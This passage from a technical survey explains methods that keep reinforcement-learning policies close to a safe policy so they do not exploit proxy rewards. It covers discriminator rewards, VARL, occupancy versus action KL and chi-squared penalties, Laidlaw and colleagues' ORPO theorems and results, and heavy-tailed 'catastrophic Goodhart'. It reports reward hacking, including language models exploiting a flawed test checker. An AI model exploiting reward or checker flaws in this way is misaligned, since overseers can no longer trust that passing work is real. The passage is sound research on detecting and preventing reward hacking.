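*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the same idea to reasoning tasks, using expert answers rather than a program that checks solutions. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers the question. The critic is given that answer alongside an expert's, writes out its reasoning, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, and a partial reward for a tie. The critic's verdict is again the objective, with a KL penalty as the regulariser.

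The tie option addresses a problem at the GAN equilibrium. When the policy's answers become as good as the expert's, a critic that judges single answers can do no better than chance, which adds noise to the reward. For a small model on mathematics problems, removing the tie option reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and judging answers singly reduced it to 36.9%. On an arithmetic puzzle, the full method solved 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning on the expert's answers and 57.7% for training with a program that checks solutions. The gap between the full method and training with the checker was wider for a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, at 57.5% against 66.2%. A discriminator can therefore provide much of the information about correctness that a direct check does, but not all of it.

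Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best score for an answer in GAD is again a log density ratio, here of teacher to student, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average. GAD trains the discriminator only on the student's latest answers, so a fault that disappears for a few updates also disappears from the discriminator's training. Ma and colleagues instead filled half of each batch with comparisons from recent steps, which raised average scores over GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points for two students and three judges.

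Their results also provide an independent test of GAD. Its average advantage over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge, which reproduces the direction of the original result but not its size. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a less resource-intensive alternative, claims that GAD is severely unstable and needs too much memory.

If the discriminator is meant to measure distance, keeping old answers distorts the measurement, because the discriminator then compares the trusted data with a mixture of present and past learners. Suppose the learner now stands on the ramp 20% of the time but did so only 5% of the time in the stored data. In an equal mixture of current and stored data, the figure is 12.5%, and the best logit falls from 3.00 to 2.53. The signal is steadier, but it understates the learner's departure from the trusted data when that departure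 is new and a penalty matters most.

The closest language-model relative of a discriminator penalty is verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, start from a task reward, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. They multiply this by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (probability that it is human)

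In VARL, the discriminator modifies the task reward instead of replacing it, so it acts as a regulariser alongside the usual KL penalty. In one experiment, the checker had a deliberate flaw. A model trained on the checker alone collapsed into exploiting the flaw, whereas VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation. In a second experiment, on program repair, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human ones, while a model trained on the tests alone rewrote whole functions.

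Multiplication removes the need for a penalty coefficient and gives no reward to an answer that looks human but is wrong. However, an exploit never earns less than an honest failure. An exploit that the discriminator gives a 5% chance of being human earns 0.05, while a failed attempt earns 0. Standard GRPO can amplify this small difference because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If seven of eight attempts fail and one exploits the flaw, the exploit is reinforced equally whether it earned 0.05 or 1. Subtracting half the discriminator's logit from the checker's reward would instead give an exploit with a logit of 3 a reward of −0.5, less than an ordinary failure. VARL probably avoided the problem in the first experiment because the model could already solve a fifth of the tasks honestly, and honest solutions earned more.

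Damani and colleagues also choose the discriminator's input. For stories, they give it a compressed description instead of the full text, so that the learner doesn't just copy superficial habits. The discriminator would not detect an exploit that doesn't show up in the chosen features.

A model called a "discriminator" doesn't necessarily estimate a density ratio. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) prompts its discriminator to judge whether a piece of reasoning is rigorous and accurate, rather than who produced it. The discriminator can therefore favour reasoning unlike anything in the trusted data.

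### Other meanings of "adversarial"

In all these methods, "adversarial" refers to the game between a classifier and the model that generates its examples, not to attacks on the learner or a search for its weaknesses.

Adversarial training against perturbed inputs has the different aim of keeping a model's output correct when someone tampers with its input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel of an image by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the classifier's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, and including such images in training reduced this to 17.9%. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be small errors in the measured positions of other cars. Robustness to those errors wouldn't stop the policy from parking on the ramp if parking earned the most reward.

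Another line of work trains an adversary to seek out failures. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) presents AdvEx-RL, which first trains an adversarial policy to violate the safety rules as effectively as it can. A separate safety policy then learns to avoid behaving like the adversary, and it acts as a firewall around whatever policy performs the task. In tests that disturbed the agent's actions and changed the environment's dynamics, AdvEx-RL outperformed seven other methods and averaged over 75% on the safety measure in continuous-action environments.

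AdvEx-RL needs a signal that marks when the adversary has caused a violation, so, as with a filter, somebody must define violations in advance. The adversary can then discover harmful behaviour that is not in any recorded data. An imitation discriminator doesn't need this definition, but it also penalises harmless new behaviour, which the adversary in AdvEx-RL is not trained to produce.

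## Why compare visited states and not only chosen actions

When both policies are neural networks, the designer can compute their action probabilities exactly for every state in the learner's log and penalise the difference, usually with KL divergence. This method, called action-distribution regularisation, takes less computation than a penalty based on a discriminator, and it is the usual way to keep a language model near its starting point during reinforcement learning. Occupancy regularisation needs the discriminator as an extra network, and gives only an estimate of the difference between the policies' visited states. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it is still worth using, because small changes in action probabilities can be disastrous and large ones can be harmless.

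One example is a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The safe policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The proxy reward favours arriving quickly and gives little weight to staying on the road. A single sharp turn sends the car over the cliff, so even a slightly higher probability of turning sharply matters a great deal.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. The discount factor is 0.999, and the safe policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of driving off the cliff at each step. One learner has raised this chance to 1 in 1,000. A second learner drives off no more often than the safe policy, but it reverses how often two throttle patterns are used, both of which move the car identically. The safe policy uses the first 99% of the time, and this learner uses the second 99% of the time. A car that goes over the cliff stays at the bottom, where all the policies act alike.

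| Learner | Share of time at the bottom | Action KL | Occupancy KL, states only | Occupancy KL, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off more often | 50% | 0.0018 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Swaps throttle patterns | 1% | 4.46 | 0 | 4.46 |

The second learner is no more dangerous than the safe policy, because both spend 1% of their discounted time at the bottom. Yet the second learner's action KL is about 2,500 times that of the first. Comparing only the visited states ranks the two learners correctly.

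The last column shows that comparing state-action pairs fixes only one of the two errors. For any two policies, the occupancy KL over pairs equals the occupancy KL over states plus the average action KL. A discriminator that receives actions therefore penalises the cliff properly but still penalises the throttle swap in full. A discriminator that receives only states avoids both errors, but Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantees for it hold only when the reward depends on the state alone.

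The first version of their paper also gives the example of a robot that waters tomatoes on a grid. The true reward counts only watering. The proxy also gives a high reward for reaching a sprinkler, where the robot perceives every tomato as watered. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a mediocre safe policy with a desired policy, which earns the most true reward, and a hacking policy, which spends most of its time at the sprinkler. The hacking policy is closer to the safe policy than the desired one is when measured by action KL. A limit on action KL tight enough to exclude the hacking policy would therefore exclude the desired one too. The desired policy is closer when measured by occupancy, because it and the safe policy both spend most of their time watering. But the example uses KL for actions and the sum of absolute differences for occupancies, so this difference in measures may account for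 some of the reversal.

### Two propositions about closeness

The first version states the argument as two propositions, both for rewards between 0 and 1. Proposition 3.1 is about action distributions. Choose any small positive numbers c₁ and δ and any large number c₂. Then there is an environment with a true reward R and a safe policy for which both of these hold:

- Some learner has an average action KL of at most c₁, yet J(safe policy, R) − J(learner, R) ≥ 1 − δ.
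- Every optimal policy has an average action KL of at least c₂.

The first part means that a learner can choose actions almost exactly as the safe policy does and still lose nearly all the reward. The proof uses two states. The agent gets no reward until it leaves the first state, then gets nearly 1 per step forever in the second. With c₁ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the safe policy leaves the first state with a probability of about 1% per step and earns 0.905. The learner never leaves and earns 0. Their action probabilities differ by only about one percentage point, but the discount factor is 0.9995, so the safe policy has plenty of time to leave.

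The second part is a weaker objection to action penalties than it appears. In the second state, one action gives slightly more reward than the other, and the safe policy almost always takes the worse one. Correcting this requires a huge change in action probabilities, but the safe policy's reward is already above 1 − δ, so the gain is less than δ. The tomato example is better evidence that an action penalty can block a worthwhile improvement.

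Proposition 3.2 is about occupancy measures. In any environment and for any reward between 0 and 1,

|J(safe policy, R) − J(learner, R)| ≤ sum over all pairs (s, a) of |μ_learner(s, a) − μ_safe(s, a)|

This bound follows from writing the return as the sum of occupancy times reward. In the two-state traffic example, where the learner ended up parked half the time, the right-hand side is 0.625 + 0.125 + 0.5 = 1.25 and the true loss is 0.5. The bound still holds if we halve the right-hand side, because the occupancy differences add up to zero and only those of one sign can lower the return. A companion result implies that no smaller fraction works for every reward.

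A similar bound exists for action distributions, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a designer would have to make the limit on action differences 100 times tighter to get the same guarantee.

If every hacking policy loses at least C of true reward, keeping the occupancy distance below C excludes them all. Laidlaw and colleagues expect C to be large in practice, which would leave the learner room to improve. But the proposition only caps the loss, so a learner within the limit can still earn somewhat less true reward than the safe policy, which already counts as reward hacking.

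### A guarantee of improvement

A later version of the paper has a theorem that can guarantee a gain. It uses one more piece of information, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the state-action pairs that the safe policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The theorem requires r to be positive. It measures each policy's gain over the safe policy in standard deviations of the reward, again over the safe policy's pairs. Theorem 5.1 then states that, for any learner that visits only pairs the safe policy also visits,

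true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ]

where χ² is the divergence of the learner's occupancy measure from the safe policy's.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the safe policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error, and the error has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². The learner's proxy gain is r times its true gain plus the average error over the pairs it visits. What remains is to find out how large this average error can be. With p/q as the density ratio of learner to safe policy,

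learner's average error = safe policy's average of (p/q − 1) · error

Subtracting 1 changes nothing, because the error averages zero under the safe policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares, which are √χ² and √(1 − r²) respectively. Subtracting this worst case from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the theorem.

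In the three-pair traffic example, χ² was 3.67, so its square root is 1.92. If r is 0.6, then √(1 − r²) is 0.8 and the worst-case error is 1.53. A learner with a proxy gain of 1.8 standard deviations is therefore guaranteed a true gain of at least (1.8 − 1.53)/0.6 = 0.45. With a proxy gain of 1.5, the lower bound is negative, so the learner may have become better or worse.

A gain of 1.8 is already close to the maximum, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², which is 1.92 at this distance. With r = 0.6, the guarantee therefore begins only once the learner achieves 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. The table gives this threshold for three correlations, along with the largest guarantee the theorem can provide when χ² is 3.67.

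| Correlation r | Share of the possible proxy gain needed | Largest guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1.20 |

We can also use the cap to check the discriminator. If the square of the measured proxy gain exceeds the estimated χ², the estimate is too low. For example, when the logit for standing on the ramp was 1 too low, the plain average put χ² at 1.15, so a proxy gain above 1.07 would reveal the error.

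Liu and colleagues later worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the proxy gain of 1.8, this raises the guarantee from 0.45 to 0.56. But both formulas become positive at the same proxy gain, here 1.53, so the learner with a gain of 1.5 still has no guarantee.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem's recommended penalty depends on r, which can't be calculated without the true reward. A designer might have people score a sample of the safe policy's behaviour and estimate r from the scores. Liu and colleagues, whose method also needs r, write that there is currently no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for the glucose simulator. Guessing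 too low is safer than guessing too high. If r is set below the real correlation, the penalty is heavier than necessary, but a learner that passes the test has still improved on the safe policy. If r is set too high, a learner can pass the test and be worse than the safe policy.

A correlation is also an average, and a rare disaster hardly affects it. The next table adds invented rewards to the three-pair example.

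| State and action | Safe policy's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Merging | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing on the ramp | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.2 | −1 |

Standing on the ramp scores highest on the proxy and lowest on the true reward, even though r is 0.89. The learner gains 0.06 standard deviations on the proxy and loses 0.81 on the true reward. The theorem handles this correctly, because its lower bound is −0.90 and the learner would score worse than the safe policy under the recommended penalty.

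That protection depends on having the right r. If the designer estimates r from a sample without any ramp stops, the two rewards are identical in the sample, so the estimate is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no ramp stops.

The support condition is also demanding because the safe policy must already do, however rarely, everything the learner will need to do. This restricts what the learner can safely explore.

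Even when all these conditions hold, a positive guarantee may be impossible to obtain. Lemma A.3 presents environments in which a better policy exists within the safe policy's support, but the lower bound isn't positive for any policy. In the proof, the agent starts in one of three states, and its choices matter in only one of them. Similarly, in the traffic example, average speed might depend mainly on how busy the highway is when the episode starts. If this initial traffic, which the learner can't change, accounts for 90% of the proxy's variance, the learner's proxy gain is at most √0.1, or about 32%, of √χ². A positive guarantee then requires an r of about 0.95 or more. With a lower r, a learner trained to maximise the bound would stay with the safe policy.

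Conversely, Lemma A.4 shows that however low r is, there is some environment in which maximising the bound leads to a policy with the best possible true reward. A designer therefore can't tell from r alone whether the penalty will leave room for improvement.

### Could a better action penalty work?

Penalties that compare actions can fail whatever divergence or weight is used. Theorem A.5 applies to any f-divergence between action distributions (the family that includes KL and χ²), averaged over the states the learner visits, and to any strictly increasing function of that average that is zero at zero. For each such penalty and each r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which a learner improves the penalised proxy reward but gets less true reward than the safe policy.

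The proof uses the same mechanism as the cliff road. One state has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, and another has the reverse. At each step, the safe policy moves from the first to the second with probability 1 − γ, and the learner doubles that probability. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If r is 0.6, the share of time spent in the first state falls from 10% to 6.7%. The learner's proxy reward rises by 0.067 standard deviations, and its true reward falls by the same amount.

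The penalty from Theorem 5.1, 0.8 times √χ², is 0.12 when χ² compares occupancy measures. This is more than the proxy gain, so the change lowers the proxy reward minus the penalty. When χ² compares action distributions, the same formula gives 0.0065, which is less than the proxy gain, so the change is still an improvement after the penalty.

By the theorem, any fixed action penalty fails in some environment. In any one environment, a heavy enough action penalty would stop the dangerous learner too, but it would also stop harmless or useful changes. For example, making the penalty on the cliff-road learners 1,000 times heavier raises the action-KL penalty from 0.0018 to 1.8 for the dangerous learner, but from 4.46 to 4,460 for the harmless one. Experiments are needed to find out how often real tasks have this structure. In the simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, occupancy penalties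 did better.

### Why χ² and not KL

The first version of the paper penalised the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The later version recommends χ² instead. The proof of Theorem 5.1 suggests this is because √χ², the root mean square of p/q − 1, limits how much error the learner can accumulate, while KL sets no comparable limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that KL can fail badly as a regulariser when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the starting policy. To construct such a policy, they choose a constant c and a high threshold t, then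 raise the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average, since each of these rewards is at least t.

Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above t, starting policy | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Probability above t, learner | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
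| KL | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.0024 |
| χ² | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 in every column, while KL shrinks towards zero and χ² grows. If the extreme values come from the error, the true reward hardly changes. Despite its name, "catastrophic Goodhart" describes a learner that gains nothing from training, not necessarily one that does harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that the weakness remains when KL compares the states that policies visit instead of the actions they choose.

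χ² has a limit too. Theorem 5.1 measures rewards in standard deviations, so the variances must be finite. If the probability of a proxy reward above t falls only as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same construction drives χ² to zero as well.

It is unclear how often heavy tails occur in practice. A bounded proxy can't have them, and average speed is bounded by the cars' top speed. For light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward rises without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. They also examined two reward models, networks trained to score a language model's text, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for texts with unusually high scores and found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by just 0.026 while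 raising KL to 13.35. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at χ² from a different problem, training language models on a fixed set of human preferences. They show that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting, and they replace it by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a popular training method. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the policy that the model is compared with, not every policy it might adopt. Their argument concerns how heavily to penalise large ratios, so it supports χ² whether the ratios compare actions or occupancy measures.

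The price of χ² is its greater sensitivity to errors in the discriminator's logits.

### Language models and agents

KL penalties on action probabilities have worked well for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the case for comparing visited states, because a KL penalty on visited states is the same as one on action probabilities when the model writes a single reply.

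Lemma A.6 treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action. Both models receive prompts from the same dataset, so the probability of the prompt cancels in the density ratio, leaving only the ratio of the reply probabilities. Every f-divergence, including KL and χ², therefore has the same value whether it is computed over actions or occupancy measures.

Lemma A.7 treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, so the log density ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the action KLs at each token. (It is the sum, not the average that the cliff-road table used.)

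This second result holds only for KL. Probability ratios multiply along a text, so the χ² values of the tokens do not add up to the χ² of the whole reply. If each of 500 tokens has a χ² of 0.01 regardless of the tokens before it, the sum is 5, but the χ² of the whole reply is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. A designer who wants the χ² guarantee for language models has to compute χ² on whole replies. This does not require a discriminator, because both models' probabilities are available.

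Lemma A.7 assumes that the environment is deterministic and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect few environments other than text generation to meet both conditions. The first condition is stronger than necessary. In longer conversations or tool use, users and tools respond unpredictably, but if the state is the entire transcript, including those responses, their probabilities are the same for both models and cancel, as the probabilities of the prompts do. The equivalence fails when different transcripts can lead to the same state, such as when the state is the contents of a database or when an agent keeps only a summary of its earlier text.

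The difference between comparing states and comparing actions can matter as much for an agent with access to a database as it did on the cliff road. Many different sequences of commands delete the same records. In a KL penalty on transcripts, a slightly higher probability of deletion is a small term among thousands of tokens, and a harmless change in the wording of the agent's messages can easily outweigh it. Comparing database contents detects the missing records however the agent words its messages. This comparison again requires a discriminator, because nobody can write down the probability that an agent will leave a database in a particular state.

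## Training with a discriminator penalty: the ORPO algorithm and its results

The objective based on Theorem 5.1 is to maximise the proxy return minus λ·√χ², where χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the learner and the safe policy. PPO can't use this formula directly, because it learns from a reward at each step and χ² is one number for a whole policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore converts the divergence into a deduction from each logged reward.

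### From one divergence to a deduction at every step

Let p again be the learner's occupancy of a state-action pair and q the safe policy's. A small update to the learner changes p by some amount Δp at each pair. These changes add up to zero, because occupancy gained at one pair comes from others. The update has three effects:

- The proxy return changes by the sum of Δp · (proxy reward).
- χ², which equals the sum of p²/q minus 1, changes by the sum of Δp · 2p/q.
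- √χ² changes by the change in χ² divided by 2√χ², which is the sum of Δp · (p/q)/√χ².

The penalised objective therefore changes by

sum of Δp · [ proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · p/q ]

This is also how much the return would change if the expression in brackets were an ordinary reward. PPO can thus improve the penalised objective by training on that expression. The equality holds only near the current policy, since p/q and χ² change along with the learner, so ORPO recomputes both in every round. With the discriminator's e^d as the estimate of p/q, the rule becomes

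edited reward = proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1)

The −1 shifts every reward by the same amount, which has no effect when the Δp add up to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues leave it out of the formula in their main text but include it in their pseudocode. The pseudocode version is better when a learner can end an episode early, because without the −1, each extra step is penalised by λ/√χ² even at pairs that both policies visit equally often.

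For KL, the same calculation gives the sum of Δp · (log(p/q) + 1). The 1 drops out again, and the deduction is simply λ·d. With λ = 1, the three-pair traffic example gives these deductions:

| State and action | Density ratio | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Merging | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Standing on the ramp | 20 | 9.92 | 3.00 |

A negative penalty is a small bonus. Cruising gets one here because the learner does it less often than the safe policy. The average penalty over the learner's own pairs is 1.92 for χ² and 0.44 for KL, which are the values of √χ² and KL respectively.

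Dividing by √χ² has a less obvious effect. Suppose the learner gradually gives up the ramp and cruises instead, while merging stays at 30%.

| Learner's share of time on the ramp | 20% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty for standing there | 9.92 | 9.88 | 9.57 |
| KL penalty for standing there | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The KL penalty fades as the learner approaches the safe policy, so a learner under KL always drifts slightly towards an exploit. The χ² penalty hardly changes, because the density ratio and √χ² shrink together. It therefore deducts a nearly constant amount, about 10λ, for each step spent standing on the ramp instead of cruising. If standing earns less than this extra amount per step, even rare extra stops lose reward. If it earns more, the learner gains by replacing all its cruising with standing.

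### One round of training

ORPO repeats six steps:

1. Run the learner and log a set of trajectories.
2. Run the safe policy and log the same number of trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator on the two logs with the logistic loss.
4. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the learner's log.
5. Replace each reward in the learner's log with the edited reward.
6. Update the learner with PPO on the edited log.

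The KL variant skips step 4 and deducts λ·d in step 5. Step 2 requires a safe policy that can run in the environment, so a designer who has only recordings could first train a network to imitate them. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small discriminator, with two layers of 256 units, in every simulator. In the traffic simulator, they ran 250 rounds of 40,000 state-action pairs, or ten million in total.

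The exponential in e^d makes training fragile, so one of ORPO's two safeguards clips the discriminator's contribution to the reward to between −δ and δ. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. The limit δ was 10 in traffic, 0.1 in the pandemic simulator, 1,000 in the tomato gridworld and ten billion in the glucose simulator, where it can do little more than prevent overflows. A low limit brings back the ceiling on the penalty that made −log D a weak deterrent.

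The other safeguard is to estimate χ² with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 1% of values before averaging. In the three-pair example, this only lowers χ² from 3.67 to 3.55. But if an exploit fills less than 1% of the learner's log, trimming can remove it from the estimate. The estimate of χ² is then too low, and because ORPO divides by its square root, every deduction grows, which at least errs on the side of caution.

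Dividing by √χ² also reduces the effect of errors in the logit. If the discriminator gives the ramp pair a logit of 2 or 4 instead of 3.00, e^d − 1 is wrong by a factor of nearly 3. The estimate of χ² moves in the same direction, so the deduction is wrong by a factor of only about 1.7, at 5.97 or 16.5 instead of 9.92.

### Results in four simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on the traffic problem and three other simulated tasks. In the glucose simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The safe policy imitates a controller that the simulator's designers tuned. In the pandemic simulator, the learner sets the level of lockdown after seeing test results, and the proxy omits the political cost of the learner's decisions. The safe policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against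 COVID-19. In the tomato gridworld, which contains the deceptive sprinkler, the safe policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

The ORPO experiments compared six penalties: χ² and KL, each applied to actions, to visited states, or to state-action pairs. Each penalty was tested at a range of coefficients, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient and the standard deviation across seeds. Higher rewards are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

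| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| χ², states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| χ², state-action pairs | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| KL, states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
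| KL, state-action pairs | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Safe policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

Without a penalty, the learner earns far less true reward than the safe policy in all four tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned PPO to produce this result, so the table doesn't show how common reward hacking is. A χ² penalty on state-action pairs raises the learner above the safe policy in every task, and in traffic and glucose it closes about 85% of the gap between the safe policy and a learner trained on the true reward.

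The evidence for comparing visited states is strongest in the glucose simulator, where neither action penalty improves on the safe policy and both state-action penalties come close to the best result. It is much weaker in traffic, where the χ² penalty scores −1.29 on actions, −1.15 on state-action pairs and −2.18 on states alone, which is barely better than the safe policy. The state-only penalty may do poorly there because its guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state. According to Liu and colleagues, who later used the same task, both of its rewards include a term for acceleration, which is the learner's action.

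In the pandemic task, the best result is −10.24, only a fifth of the way from −12.26 to −2.65. The penalty prevents a disaster there but allows little improvement. The −10.24 comes from KL, so χ² isn't the best choice in every task.

Two other entries are misleading. State-only KL in traffic has a respectable median of −1.34, but its standard deviation is 22.6, roughly what we would expect if four runs succeeded and the fifth blocked the ramp. In the tomato gridworld, the main table understates KL. The full results in the appendix include medians of 7.62 for states and 7.32 for state-action pairs at another coefficient, though these are still well below χ². Training on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit in the tomato task, since both χ² occupancy penalties beat it. The safe policy used for those penalties could already water tomatoes, whereas the policy trained on the true reward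 had to learn how.

### A language-model test without a discriminator

The fifth environment is a language model. The trained model's and the safe policy's probabilities for a reply are both available, so Laidlaw and colleagues computed the penalty from their exact ratio, without a discriminator, and added it to the PPO loss. The safe policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

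| Training | True reward | Median win rate against the safe policy | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0–54.0% |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9–53.8% |
| Safe policy | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | – | – |

GPT-4o-mini judged the win rates. Both penalties gave only a small gain over the safe policy. The clearest difference between them is reliability, since one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking. χ² was also easier to tune. Five of the χ² coefficients tried, spanning a factor of 100, gave a median reward above the safe policy's. Only two KL coefficients did, and they differ by a factor of about three. The table has no row for training on the true reward because Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack the large reward model too.

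The comparison may be unfair to KL. For a reply with log ratio d, the added terms are

- KL: d + e^(−d) − 1
- χ²: e^d + e^(−d) − 2

The KL and χ² terms both average to the right divergence, but each training step follows the slope of the loss with the sampled replies held fixed. The slope of the KL term is 1 − e^(−d), which never exceeds 1. An ordinary KL penalty, subtracted from the reward, pushes an untypical reply down with strength d. At d = 3, the ordinary penalty has a strength of 3, compared with 0.95 for the KL term used here. The slope of the χ² term keeps growing with the ratio and is about 20 at the same point. The experiment therefore probably understates what a KL penalty in the reward would achieve. The experiment also penalises χ² itself, whereas the theorem calls for its square root.

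### Ablations and a better-trained discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues varied two features of ORPO, using the best χ² occupancy penalty for each simulator (state-only for the pandemic, state-action pairs elsewhere).

| Version | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Policy trained before discriminator | −1.24 | −11.51 | −48.2 | 8.97 |
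| Clipping limit × 0.1 | −1.18 | −10.77 | −47.7 | 9.21 |
| Clipping limit × 10 | −1.24 | −10.73 | −47.9 | 9.20 |

If the policy trains before the discriminator, the discriminator that adjusts its rewards was last trained on the previous version of the policy. This order made every result slightly worse and, in the pandemic task, more than doubled the spread between seeds. Training needs a clipping limit, but the limit doesn't need fine tuning.

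These tests did not examine how long the discriminator trains in each round. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation gives it only a few gradient updates, so it underfits, and the learner still visits some pairs the safe policy never visits. They trained ORPO*, which differs from the original only in training the discriminator for much longer. ORPO* spent far less time on those pairs and had a higher worst-case return, which is the lowest true return compatible with the assumed correlation.

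ORPO's developers detected no unvisited pairs under any policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. But they identify such pairs by an infinite output from the discriminator, and they acknowledge that a discriminator that misses rare events would give the same result. More data is a slow remedy for estimation errors. Their bound on the error in the density ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

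Max-Min, a successor to ORPO, keeps the discriminator and PPO but trains the learner directly on the exact formula for the worst case. A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. A designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the learner is most likely to sacrifice.

Max-Min had the best worst-case returns in the reported environments and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly to be expected, since Max-Min trains on the quantity that the test measures. A fairer test, run on the traffic and pandemic tasks, averaged each policy's return over 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each level of correlation. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlation levels. Linear Max-Min did worse when the true reward contained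 features it had not trained with.

### Choosing λ without the true reward

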